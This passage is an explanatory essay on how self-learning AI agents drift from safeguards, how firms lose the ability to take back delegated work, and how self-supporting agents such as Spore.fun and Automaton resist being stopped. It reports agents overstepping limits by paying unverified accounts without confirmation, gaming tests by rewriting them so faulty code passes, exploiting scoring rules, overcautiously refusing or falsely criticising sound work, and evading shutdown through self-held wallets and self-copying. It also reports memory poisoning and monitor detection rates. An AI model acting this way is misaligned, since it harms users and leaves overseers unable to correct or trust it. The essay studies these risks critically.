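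Newer models have the same problem. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) tested Claude models and GPT-5.6 in November. During a minor coding chore, such as deleting an old to-do file, the user told the agent to stop asking for confirmation, and the agent wrote a note for later sessions. In a new session, it faced a high-stakes task, such as a $1.2 million payment run that included an unverified account. Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted without the necessary check less than 1% of the time, but with notes, Sonnet did so in 66% to 81% of runs and Opus in 35% to 58%, depending on the type of task.

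Liang and colleagues distinguish two ways this can happen. An agent may write a note that is broader than what the user said, so that "no need to check with me" about one file becomes a rule about all actions. Or it may apply a correctly limited note too widely. Using full transcripts of the same conversations usually caused less harm than using the notes, which suggests that much of the damage happens when the agent summarises. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) describes the difficulty as having to decide what is worth remembering before knowing what comes next.

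These rates don't show how often such failures happen in practice, because Liang and colleagues designed the scenarios to expose them and loaded the notes automatically. The same caution applies to *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026), which compared learning versions of three recent models with frozen copies. The learning agents failed 43.9% of the final safety tests and the frozen ones failed none, but a search procedure had selected the tests to produce this difference. Across all 3,435 test versions that the search tried, the learning agents failed 32% and the frozen ones 24%. This is a fairer comparison, although the search still steered towards failures.

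### What a reviewer can miss

The manager could not keep her agent safe just by reading its notes every Friday. She would also have to test what the agent does with them. Liang and colleagues rated 599 notes and found that 93% were broader than the user's instruction, but the breadth of the notes did not consistently predict how often agents acted unsafely.

Failures that come from an agent's tools can be hard to detect from its reasoning. One agent in SEABench wrote a tool that revealed private details unless the caller asked it to hide them. A programmer could spot this in the code, but someone watching the agent's reasoning would see only a routine call to a familiar tool. Das and colleagues built a monitor that reads such reasoning, and it caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs while wrongly flagging 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the failures that came from changed instructions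 or memories, but only 55% of those that came from tools.

Learning can also undermine the tests that reviewers rely on. Programmers use automated tests to find faults, and sometimes a test is out of date and needs rewriting. Liang and colleagues had agents make ten legitimate repairs of this kind and keep notes. They then gave the agents a correct test and a program with a fault, such as a permission check that gave unknown users an administrator's rights. Claude Sonnet 5 hid the fault by changing the test in 82% of runs with notes and 3% of runs without memory. A reviewer who saw only the passing tests would conclude that the program was secure.

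On a separate benchmark of cheating on tests, similar notes raised Opus 4.8's rate from 29% to 74% but barely affected Fable 5, the strongest Claude model in the study. Greater capability evidently doesn't determine whether such notes increase cheating.

Cursor's experience is more encouraging because the company tests each new version of Composer before releasing it and monitors it afterwards. Jackson and colleagues describe two unwanted behaviors that Cursor caught. The company had been discarding examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so Composer could avoid a penalty on hard tasks by issuing one. Composer also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, since it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor changed the scoring in both cases. However, both behaviors showed up in things the company already measured, and it couldn't have reported any that it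 missed.

### Putting caution back

If memories of finished tasks make an agent too willing to act, memories of refusals might correct this. Zhao and colleagues mixed 50 harmful tasks into the agents' experience. When the memory included refusals of these tasks, the attack success rate rose much less, but the agents completed fewer harmless tasks because they refused too often.

Liang and colleagues saw a similar overcorrection in a different setting. Some users told the agent that they had suffered because earlier feedback had missed their mistakes. With notes from these conversations, Opus 4.7 claimed to find flaws in 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%. In both studies the agents learned a general tendency to refuse or criticise instead of learning when refusal or criticism was appropriate.

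Simple instructions help somewhat. When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decision, it refused 66.9% of harmful requests, up from 54.4% but still far below the original 99.4%. Adding safety training after a model had trained itself raised its share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%.

Checking each lesson separately has worked better. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied agents that save procedures as reusable skills. Their method inspects each skill when the agent writes it, deletes unsafe steps, and reviews the skill's record before each reuse. It cut harmful behaviour in later sessions from 21.3% to 4.0%, and during the learning period the agents completed almost as many benign tasks as before. But the unsafe skills came from deliberately malicious tasks, in which the harmful step is easier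 to recognise than the risk in a note such as "do not ask for confirmation", which contains no harmful step.

### Drift with the off switch intact

These studies show agents drifting away from safeguards they had at the start, but not that anyone lost the power to stop an agent. The researchers decided when learning began and ended, and Das and colleagues switched learning off before every safety test. They could also have emptied the memory at any time. None of these results depends on an agent resisting shutdown.

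The drift does weaken people's ability to direct an agent. Suppose the manager relies on the purchasing agent to ask her before it pays a new supplier. After a month of notes it no longer asks, although nobody has changed its instructions. If she notices, she can regain control by deleting the note that caused the change or restoring an earlier version of the agent. If she doesn't, she is like Wiener's factory owner, who had a working off switch but didn't realize he needed it while the bottles piled up. How serious the drift becomes therefore depends largely on how long it goes unnoticed.

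### The purchasing agent over 90 nights

Suppose that each nightly update has a 0.5% chance of making the agent unsafe in some way, for instance by teaching it to skip the check on new suppliers. If the nights are independent, the chance of at least one such change in *n* nights is:

*P*(*n*) = 1 − (1 − 0.005)^*n*

At an invented rate of 0.5% a night, the risk compounds to 3.4% over 7 nights and 36% over 90. A risk that looks negligible on any one night can therefore become substantial over a quarter.

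Reviewing the agent more often doesn't make unsafe changes rarer. At this rate the firm should expect about 1.8 of them a year whether it reviews the agent weekly or quarterly. The interval determines how long each one lasts. If every review finds and removes all unsafe changes, the results are:

| Time between reviews | Chance of an unsafe change before the next review | Days a year on which the agent is unsafe |
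|---|---|---|
| 7 nights | 3.4% | About 7 |
| 90 nights | 36% | About 72 |

Reviewers can miss a lot, so assuming a perfect reviewer is generous. If each review misses half of the unsafe changes, an unsafe change that is still present when a review begins will last one more interval on average, or another week in the first case and another three months in the second.

The calculation also assumes that the risk is the same every night and that one update never undoes the harm of another. The experiments give reason to doubt that the risk is constant. Zhao and colleagues saw most of the decline early, which would justify more frequent reviews in the first weeks. In the customer-service simulation, a single rewarded mistake caused a sudden change, so an unusual event may matter more than the number of nights. The nights are also unlikely to be independent. If a supplier runs a month of misleading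 discounts, the agent may learn the same bad lesson repeatedly. For the same average rate, such clustering makes a quarter with no unsafe change more likely, but the bad periods worse.

Testing each update before it takes effect, as Cursor does, lowers the nightly risk itself. If the tests catch four out of five unsafe updates, the risk falls to 0.1% a night, and the chance of at least one unsafe update taking effect over 90 nights falls to 8.6%. But the firm would struggle to confirm such figures from experience. To be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.5%, it would need about 600 nights without an unsafe change, by the rule used for the elevators, and the agent would change 600 times over that period.

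### An adaptive controller in 1967

Engineers faced the dangers of self-adjusting systems long before language models. The X-15, an American rocket plane, flew to the edge of space and back. Its control surfaces had to move a long way to have much effect in thin air, but the same movements could have a violent effect in dense air. The third X-15 therefore had an adaptive controller, the MH-96, which adjusted how strongly it moved the controls in response to an error, known as its gain.

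On 15 November 1967, Michael Adams flew this aircraft to 266,000 feet. According to *On the Frontier* (1984), Richard Hallion's history for NASA, an electrical disturbance had made the control system less effective, and the plane drifted off its heading and went into a spin at about five times the speed of sound. Adams came out of the spin at 118,000 feet, upside down and diving, but high enough that he might have levelled out and landed. Then the adaptive controller began to oscillate, which prevented it from lowering its gain as the air grew denser. The plane was falling at 160,000 feet a minute, so Adams had about 20 seconds to act. It pitched up and down more and more violently until it broke apart at around 65,000 feet, killing him.

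The controller took away Adams's chance to recover, but it didn't start the emergency. The accident board concluded that he had lost control through a combination of distraction, a misread instrument and possibly vertigo, with the electrical disturbance adding to his workload. The people on the ground couldn't warn him that he was off course because they had no display of the plane's heading, and the board recommended installing one.

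The MH-96 was much simpler than a learning agent. It kept no lasting memories, and it adjusted settings its engineers understood. The crash shows that even narrow adaptation can fail faster than a person can respond. But it does not clearly support freezing a system, because the controller failed by getting stuck at a setting that no longer suited the conditions.

### Freezing a system, or limiting its changes

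A maker can avoid drift from learning by freezing the system before release. This was long the usual choice in medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) noted in a 2019 discussion paper that the AI-based medical software it had authorised typically used frozen algorithms, which it called "locked". A maker that wanted to change one significantly might have to apply to the FDA again.

In 2022 Congress gave the FDA a way to approve some changes in advance, through a *predetermined change control plan*. Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance on AI-enabled devices, the manufacturer should use the plan to describe the specific changes it intends to make, explain how it will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as the device stays within its intended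 use.

For example, the maker of a program that finds lung tumours in scans might plan to retrain it for a new type of scanner. The plan could require the new version to find at least 95% of the tumours in a fixed set of scans and to raise no more false alarms than the old one. The guidance allows both automatic and manual updates, so a plan can in principle cover a device that learns in use. However, the changes must be specific enough for the maker to verify, so a plan to let the program learn whatever improves its results would be unlikely to qualify.

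The EU's AI Act also permits continued learning within limits. Article 15 covers high-risk systems that keep learning after they reach the market. Their makers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, and must take suitable measures against any such feedback loops. The purchasing agent was in a loop of this kind, with empty shelves and smaller orders reinforcing each other, but it would probably fall outside the rule because buying spare parts isn't among the Act's high-risk uses. Article 43 is close to the American approach. Changes that the maker specified and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications, so they don't require a new assessment.

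These rules are harder to apply to memory notes. A note is an output that becomes an input to later work, so it creates a feedback loop in the ordinary sense, but it isn't obvious that "the user prefers not to be asked" is a biased output. A plan made in advance could also test the wrong thing. Shao and colleagues' coding agent learned from software repairs and became worse at refusing harmful requests. A maker who tested only its repairs would never have discovered this. The tests therefore have to cover safeguards nobody meant to change as well as the skill the maker wants to improve. They also have to be automatic, because agents write notes too often for anyone to apply to a regulator each time.

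### What freezing costs

A frozen agent doesn't learn from its mistakes or adapt when its surroundings change. Microsoft observes that an agent in use can lose accuracy "without a single code change" because customers begin to ask for things its makers did not prepare it for. In SEABench, the learning agents completed 47.2% of the final tasks, compared with 35.7% for their frozen counterparts. These tasks came from the same search for safety failures, so the size of the gap may not carry over to ordinary work. One of the nine combinations of model and learning method got worse because the agent had rewritten its tools to suit only the tasks it had practised on. Anthropic reports a much larger benefit at Harvey, a legal software company. In Harvey's own tests, its agents completed about six times as many tasks after it introduced dreaming.

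The warehouse firm can estimate what freezing its agent would cost. Suppose the firm spends $100,000 a week on stock, and a frozen agent's orders cost 0.3% more than those of an agent that learns every night in the first week, 0.6% more in the second, and so on. The extra cost is $300 in the first week, $600 in the second and $3,900 in the thirteenth, for a total of $27,300 over the quarter.

It could also let a copy of the agent learn every night without placing any orders, test the copy once a week, and put it to work only if it passes. The working agent would then never be more than a week out of date, and this would add at most $3,900 a quarter plus the cost of testing. Whether that is worth paying depends on how much an unsafe order could cost and whether the tests would detect that the agent had stopped asking about new suppliers.

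## How delegation that could be taken back becomes permanent

Once the purchasing agent has gone a year without a serious mistake, someone at the firm will ask why it still pays people to check the orders. Suppose it costs $4 for a buyer to check an order, and a bad order costs the firm $300 on average. If the agent gets one order in 50 wrong, a buyer who catches every mistake saves the firm an average of $6 per order, which is more than the check costs. If the agent improves to one in 200, the saving falls to $1.50, and checking every order loses money.

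The manager would have good reason to stop the checks. But in her calculation she assumes that last year's error rate will hold for an agent that is still learning. She also puts no value on what buyers pick up while they check, such as which supplier has started delivering late. The firm would need that knowledge to do its own purchasing again. A firm can lose the power to take back a delegated decision through a series of handovers that each made sense.

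### From approving orders to needing the agent

With invented times, the series might run like this:

| What changes | Time needed to take purchasing back |
|---|---|
| The agent drafts orders and the buyers approve them | None |
| The agent sends orders itself and the buyers check a sample | A day or two |
| The sample always looks fine, so the buyers stop reading it and do other work | About a month, while they relearn prices and suppliers |
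| Both buyers retire and the firm doesn't replace them | About two years, to hire and train a new department |
| Competitors automate their purchasing too and cut their prices | Still two years, but each month now costs more |

While the buyers are on the staff, the manager can take purchasing back by telling them to do it. After they retire, she needs people she doesn't have. Whether she can afford to wait for them depends on *c*, the monthly cost of working without the agent, *T*, the number of months needed to rebuild, and *R*, the firm's reserves. Going back is possible while

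*c* × *T* < *R*

Suppose that working without the agent costs $40,000 a month in extra stock and lost sales. Going back takes one month and costs $40,000 while the firm still has its buyers, but two years and $960,000 once they have left. A firm with $500,000 in reserve therefore can't take the work back after its buyers leave, even though the agent hasn't changed and its stop button still works. A firm with $1 million could barely afford to, until its competitors cut their prices and the monthly cost rises to $70,000, or $1.68 million over two years.

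The manager made each of the firm's decisions knowingly, but nobody decided that the firm should never again buy its own stock. The overall loss of control is deliberate only if somebody foresaw the combined effect of those decisions and went ahead anyway.

### Why people stop checking

Long before anyone supervised a language model, engineers and psychologists studied supervisors who stop checking. In "Ironies of Automation", published in 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the human operator's contribution may be, and explained why the operator is badly placed to make it. If a firm uses a computer because human judgement isn't good enough, a human can't reliably judge the computer's decisions. Even a highly motivated person can't pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Skills also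 fade without practice, so a once-experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may lack the skill to take over when the machine fails.

Later research found that people who supervise a reliable system become complacent. They begin to assume that it can't fail, and they stop checking it. This happened in aviation, shipping, driving and industrial plants, among experts as much as novices, and training did little to prevent it. People with several other tasks were especially likely to neglect the automated one. Supervisors were better at noticing failures when the automation was less reliable, because they didn't trust it.

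Some invented figures show what this does to a firm that counts on its reviewer:

| Wrong orders per 1,000 | Share the reviewer catches | Wrong orders that go out |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | 10 |
| 10 | 10% | 9 |
| 1 | 0% | 1 |

Cutting the agent's mistakes from 50 to 10 hardly helps the firm, because the reviewer has stopped reading the orders. At one mistake per 1,000 orders, it no longer matters much whether she reads them. The firm is worst off when the system is reliable enough that people stop checking it but still makes enough mistakes to need checking.

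Public agencies have had the same trouble with software that learns from data. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a program scored calls to a child welfare hotline to help caseworkers decide which to follow up. Caseworkers felt tempted to adjust their own risk estimates to match its scores. In Washington, D.C., a risk assessment system was used for 14 years before anyone successfully challenged it in court, and people had long assumed it had been rigorously validated.

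People can also trust machines too little. In the 1950s the psychologist Paul Meehl argued that simple statistical rules predict patients' behaviour better than doctors do. Large reviews have since supported him, yet many doctors still prefer their own intuition, and people in many other settings choose a human who performs worse than the available machine. The evidence of too little trust and the evidence of too much may describe different stages of use. People can be reluctant to accept a machine they haven't used, yet slow to doubt it after a year without trouble. If so, early scepticism does little to prevent later dependence.

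### When handing over adds to control

The case for delegation rests on the bottom row of that table. Few drivers of automatic cars could take over the gearbox, and many have forgotten how to change gear by hand or never learned. People don't generally think these drivers have lost control of their cars, because the gearbox almost never fails and the driver still decides where to go and when to stop.

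Chin and colleagues take control to mean reliably getting what one sets out to get, so a person who delegates well has more control than one who insists on deciding and does it badly. One program predicted US Supreme Court rulings correctly 75% of the time, compared with 60% for a group of 83 legal experts. A company that plans around those rulings will be caught unprepared more often if pride leads it to trust the experts over the program.

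However, a program that is right 75% of the time is far less reliable than a gearbox, even though it beats the experts, and people trust systems in this range too much. Beating a human is therefore a poor test of whether to stop supervising. The owner also needs to know how the system performs in the rare cases that matter most, and she must still be able to change its goal.

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, recommend dividing tasks so that people do real work instead of watching a screen. At many borders, electronic gates check passports while officers and sniffer dogs handle what the gates can't. The warehouse firm could keep one buyer to purchase a tenth of its product lines by hand, changing the selection every month. If that cut the time to rebuild from 24 months to six, going back would cost $240,000 at the original $40,000 a month, which the firm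 with $500,000 could afford. But it would have to pay the buyer's salary for years, and it might never need to go back.

### Which handovers are explicit decisions

In their report for Apollo Research, Stix and colleagues propose that decision-makers manage the risk of losing control through three things outside the AI model itself, because researchers don't yet understand well enough how a model's own capabilities and tendencies contribute:

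- *Deployment context* is what people use the system for and where. For the warehouse, this is buying stock for a firm that goes bankrupt if it has none.
- *Affordances* are the resources and opportunities the system has for affecting the world, such as a bank account and a login at each supplier.
- *Permissions* are what the system may do with them, such as placing orders up to $5,000 without asking.

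Before delegating more to an agent, the firm should ask whether a failure could spread to other systems, whether the agent needs a given affordance, and what each action that affordance allows could lead to. It should grant only the permissions the task requires, and weigh the benefit of each new one against the risks of less human oversight. Stix and colleagues also warn that more advanced systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting more permissions.

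This scheme makes several of the handovers visible. Somebody chose to use the agent for purchasing, gave it the bank account and removed the approval step, and each choice could be recorded with a name and a date. But when a buyer stops reading the orders, none of the three changes, and the agent still formally needs her approval. The decision not to replace the retired buyers is also explicit, but it is made in the staffing budget, so a review of the agent's permissions would miss it. The people responsible for the agent may therefore never discuss that decision, even though it does the most to make the delegation irreversible.

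Stix and colleagues exclude human disempowerment from their study because it is too uncertain for their method. They do expect economic and strategic pressure to put AI systems into higher-stakes settings with broader permissions, until society reaches what they call a "state of vulnerability". AI systems would then have, or be able to get, enough access and capability that wrong goals or an ordinary malfunction could trigger a loss of control. They think giving systems the right goals wouldn't be enough, because nobody can rule out malfunctions in advance, and that people would have to keep preventing a loss of control indefinitely through monitoring, technical limits and emergency plans.

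### When everyone depends on the agents

The firm's last step toward dependence came when its competitors automated too. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) extends this to whole societies. It argues that incremental AI development could erode human influence over the economy, culture and the state until the loss became an existential catastrophe, even without a sudden jump in capability or hostile AI.

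The argument is that institutions serve people partly because they can't function without them. People steer institutions openly by voting and by choosing what to buy, but a government also needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a company needs workers, who can strike or resign. If AI can do these jobs more cheaply, every institution that replaces people gains an advantage, and each replacement removes a reason to listen to people. Losing influence in one place also makes it harder to keep elsewhere. For example, workers without wages have less to spend and less money with which to influence politics.

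*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces one such path, in which capable AI comes into widespread use, people lose economically viable work, and eventually they can't afford basic needs. It classifies the risk as unintentional and attributes it to many actors together. Center for Humane Technology's *Why Loss of Control Is Not Science Fiction* describes people slowly and voluntarily handing over control for convenience as far more probable than a sudden takeover.

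AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* reaches a similar conclusion more briefly. It argues that AI systems will become much better than people at making decisions, so people will give them most decisions where competence matters. It adds that the systems will often be able to take over other decisions by manipulating the situation, and that if they make most decisions, humans lose control of the future.

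That last step needs a further argument. The purchasing agent makes thousands of decisions a day and the manager almost none, yet she is in charge as long as she can change its goal or replace it. Kulveit and colleagues explain how people might also lose the ability to change the goal. On their account, the number of decisions AI makes matters less than whether anyone still needs human cooperation.

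*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both this scenario and a related one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh for not fully explaining their mechanisms. It finds that such accounts assume, explicitly or not, that AI will keep progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. But disempowerment on this scale would probably disrupt the progress that causes it. Companies that replace their workers also lose customers, and voters who lose their jobs could still, for some years, vote to stop data centre construction. These reactions might be too late or too weak, but anyone who argues that human influence will disappear has to explain why people wouldn't use it while they have it.

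Delegation may become permanent because everyone waits for someone else to act. In *Is Anyone in Control of AI?*, Rhodes (2026) observes that AI companies say only the government can slow them down, the government says the market will set the pace, and both say they can't stop because of China. He calls it a myth that nothing can be done. A regulator could change the last row of the warehouse table by requiring every firm to keep some human buyers, since no firm would then lose sales to the others by doing so. Rival armies have no such regulator. *Keep The Future Human* asks what happens to warfare when generals must constantly defer to AI or give the enemy a decisive advantage.

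### AI research done by AI

The clearest current case is AI companies' own work. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. The company also estimates, using ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision. Hobbhahn (2026) points out in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* that that second share was below 1% in February.

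Neither figure measures control, since engineers who write none of the code can still determine what gets built if they can understand the design and inspect the result. Another figure in the filing is more relevant to inspection: daily code contributions per engineer were more than 45 times the 2024 level. At that rate, an engineer who once had an hour to read a certain amount of code now has about 80 seconds. She may not need to read it all, since automated tests and other models can check much of it. But then her control depends on how good those checks are, which can't be inferred from the share of code that Claude writes.

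The word "led" is similarly unclear about what human supervisors do. They may choose a project's aim, question its results and sometimes end it, or they may only approve a summary. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing the share of AI-led work along with measures of how computing power is allocated and how well people can oversee agents and intervene in what they do. The oversight measure is the most relevant to whether the company can take the work back.

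Outsiders have little evidence about automated AI research, and CSET's *When AI Builds AI* found that almost all of it came from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Anthropic gave the evaluator METR extensive access in the autumn, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but METR thinks they may already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

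By the test used for the warehouse, Anthropic could probably still take its research back, because the researchers haven't left. It would have to work much more slowly for a while, and outsiders can't easily tell how much the researchers have forgotten. Competition is the greater obstacle. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a comment by an OpenAI employee who posts as roon, who says that whatever an organisation's original goal, it ends up bringing AI about faster and "giving more of oneself to it".

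### Is losing control the plan?

Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, argued in September that OpenAI and Anthropic intend to have AI systems do most of the work of developing better AI. People would read experiment results, review AI-written reports and try to check that the systems were still on task. She writes that there isn't enough human attention to monitor as many automated researchers as the companies hope to run. She describes a manager who has barely finished one report on a new generation of models when the next arrives. Such a report might say that two years of work took two weeks, but its author would be an AI that nobody is sure they can trust.

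Piper has strong evidence that the companies plan to automate research, because she quotes them. OpenAI says it is making progress toward an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and Anthropic says it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI. (Piper calls this the plan for "next spring", a year earlier than OpenAI's date.) But the companies describe delegation with people still supervising. Piper's title is accurate only if the supervision won't work and the companies know it.

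Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that as systems become more capable, "the results become harder to interpret". If a company expects its supervisors to understand less and still plans to rely on the systems more, it has foreseen that its control will weaken, even though that isn't its aim. The company could answer that better tools will make up for the lost understanding.

The wider dispute over "handoverism", the idea of planning to let AI take charge, depends on those tools. Mowshowitz reports that the computer scientist Boaz Barak wants people to keep control by using AI to monitor AI, with well-behaved systems staying ahead of dangerous ones. Barak thinks the present course will fail. In Mowshowitz's view, Barak's alternative would require a cap on the rate of progress, which Barak doesn't know how to set. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the researcher Jan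 Leike both reject handoverism. Mowshowitz accepts that Amodei has been consistent about this, but knows of only one alternative to handing over that isn't at least as bad, which is not to build superintelligent AI.

AI monitors ease the shortage of attention because, unlike people, they don't become less vigilant after half an hour, though someone then has to check the monitors. A manager who can't read 4,000 orders can read an alert from a program that does, but after a year without alerts she has to decide whether all is well or the monitor is broken. She could test it by planting a few bad orders and seeing whether it reports them. Such tests work for faults she can think of and insert, but they are harder to design for research that the supervisors don't understand.

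### Proposals to slow the handover

According to the think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Amodei (2026) took up the idea that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up.

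On 30 November, both leading companies made more specific offers. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems with little human involvement. As a small first step, which it calls an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research into more capable models. It has also delayed training its next model, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

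The wait gives people two weeks to examine a model before it helps build its successor. This is useful if two weeks is long enough to find any problems and the company acts on them. The wait doesn't return any work to people, because the previous model can continue the research in the meantime. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the offer hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that recursive self-improvement might take six more generations of Claude to reach its most dangerous stage. Six waits add up to 84 days, and the real delay would be shorter because the older models keep working.

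Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomes Amodei's essay as a step in the right direction but wants AI research paused as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. They disagree about the last row of the warehouse table. A company that takes its research back would fall behind rivals that kept going, but would lose only time if they stopped too.

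OpenAI proposes limiting how capable AI becomes, rather than how quickly companies put it to use. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, write that the need for people to keep control is a reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to humans. According to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, the leading companies would agree on limits that could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improve, and would have to show that their safeguards work before passing each one. Altman and Brockman argue that even AI with the right goals may be beyond human control if it is far beyond human understanding.

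A limit needs a measure. Pachocki had suggested perplexity a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If *p* is the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Better models have lower perplexity, so the limit would be a minimum. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, objected on 4 December that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Two models that predict text equally well can differ greatly in what they can do after further training.

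Even a perfect measure would address only part of the problem. Keeping models closer to human ability makes it more likely that a supervisor can follow their work, but it doesn't ensure that she reads it or limit how much of the work they do. The firm came to depend on its purchasing agent, for example, even though the agent was better than the buyers only at buying spare parts.

According to Mowshowitz, Apollo Research has asked for AI companies to report to the government how much of their research process they have automated. These reports would be more useful if each company also had to estimate how long the same work would take without its newest models, and base that estimate on a recent attempt.

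## Agents built so that nobody can stop them

Some builders set out to make agents independent, unlike the warehouse firm, which came to depend on its purchasing agent through decisions made for other reasons. Spore.fun, which opened in December 2024, bred AI agents that had to support themselves without human direction. Automaton, which appeared in February 2026, is software for running agents that its makers say need "no human operator". Both projects resemble the founder's order for an agent that his successors can't redirect or switch off, and they show how much control a builder can give up in practice.

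### Breeding agents in a live market

Marvin Tong and a team at Phala Network, which rents out secure computing power, built Spore.fun as an experiment in artificial evolution. In older experiments such as Tierra and Avida, digital organisms evolved for a while and then stopped producing anything new, perhaps because their closed worlds gave them nothing further to adapt to. Tong's team exposed its agents to real markets and people. For *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) followed the project for four months, reading 17,214 posts by the first agent, tracing payments and interviewing the core developers.

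Each agent was a language model with a memory, an account on the social network X and a cryptocurrency wallet. It began by issuing a meme coin, a token that people buy mainly to speculate, and used the proceeds to rent the computer it ran on. If the coin's total value reached $500,000, the agent could reproduce. Its child received its settings with random changes, for instance to how often it posted. If the coin did not reach that value within a set period, such as 14 days, the agent was required to destroy itself and transfer its money to a common fund.

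The first agent had two children, Adam and Eve, and later generations added six, four and one. By May 2025 all 13 descendants had died, while the first agent still had about $114,000. Hu and Rong accept that this short run didn't produce the endless novelty the experiment was meant to produce.

Adam and Eve had identical code and used the same model, but after about two weeks they reacted differently to a proposal that people should help design the agents' offspring. A post on Adam's account rejected any "human-interaction features", while one on Eve's welcomed the idea. Hu and Rong attribute this mainly to the agents' different memories. However, language models' outputs also vary by chance, and one reaction from each agent can't show how much chance contributed. A person, Tong, then turned the two posts into policy by writing separate rules for the two families.

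Strangers also found a way to steer the agents. They repeated an insult until it filled an agent's memory and the agent started using it. The office workers who trained an elevator to wait for them took some control from its designer in much the same way.

The developers also intervened. Traders and bots known as snipers watched the agents' wallets and bought up each new coin the moment it appeared, which ruined the launch for ordinary buyers, so the developers rewrote the launch procedure twice to protect new agents. They also kept a kill switch that let them end any agent at will.

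### Earn or stop

Conway Research's *Automaton* is free software for running an agent that has to support itself. The person who starts the agent, whom Conway Research calls its creator, gives it a name and a first instruction. The agent makes its own wallet, then repeatedly chooses an action, carries it out and looks at the result. It can rewrite its own code and install new tools while it runs. If it makes enough money, it can rent another computer and start a child agent with a separate wallet.

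When the agent's balance runs low, it switches to a cheaper language model and drops less important tasks. Close to zero, it does as little as possible while it looks for income, and at zero it stops. It also has three laws that it cannot edit. The first forbids it to harm people and takes priority over its survival. The second requires it to earn its living honestly, and the third forbids deception but lets it withhold its reasoning from strangers.

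The zero-balance rule automatically shuts an agent down when it runs out of money, whether or not it has done harm. Suppose two agents each cost $3 a day to run, and one earns $1 a day from honest work while the other earns $20 a day from spam. The rule stops the honest agent and leaves the spammer with enough money to create child agents. The second law forbids spam, so preventing this depends largely on whether an agent still follows its laws when its money is running out.

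COAI Research's *When AI Earns Its Own Existence* argues that this is when stated values and actual behaviour are most likely to diverge. It adds that the agent's own code enforces the laws, and the agent can change most of that code. COAI Research didn't test Automaton, so the argument relies on research into other systems. The paper also concedes that current versions probably can't do serious harm.

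*Criticized by Vitalik Buterin for veering off course* (Nancy, 2026) reported that Automaton had more than 18,000 registered agents within days. The figure shows interest in the project, but not how many agents kept running or earned anything.

### Keys, bills, goals and computers

Someone who wants to stop an ordinary agent can freeze its money, stop paying its bills, change its goal or switch off its computer. Intervening is the last step in the control loop, and the designers of self-supporting agents try to remove all four of these ways to do it.

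Some developers make it hard to cut off an agent's money by letting the agent hold the private key to its own cryptocurrency wallet. The key is a secret number, and whoever has it can spend the money in the wallet. A bank can block an account, but usually no institution can block a cryptocurrency wallet. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) calls giving agents their own keys a poor fit for autonomous agents, and recommends that owners instead delegate limited authority, with spending caps and a way to revoke it in an emergency.

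Spore.fun did the opposite and kept the keys in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that even the computer's owner can't read. The seal makes it harder for outsiders to monitor the agent as well as to intervene, because they can't inspect what happens inside, although the agent's posts and payments remain public.

An agent that pays its own bills doesn't stop when a sponsor loses interest. If it takes no orders after launch, nobody can correct a goal that turns out to be wrong. And if it copies itself to other computers, switching off one computer leaves the other copies running.

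The two projects removed less than this:

| Power | Who had it in Spore.fun | Who has it with Automaton |
|---|---|---|
| Spending the money | The agent, inside sealed hardware | The agent, on a computer that someone else runs |
| Paying the bills | The agent, with money from people who bought its coin | The creator, until the agent earns enough |
| Changing the goal | The developers, who could rewrite the rules for later agents | The creator at the start; afterwards the agent can rewrite most of its code |
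| Switching it off | The developers | Whoever runs the computer or the language model |

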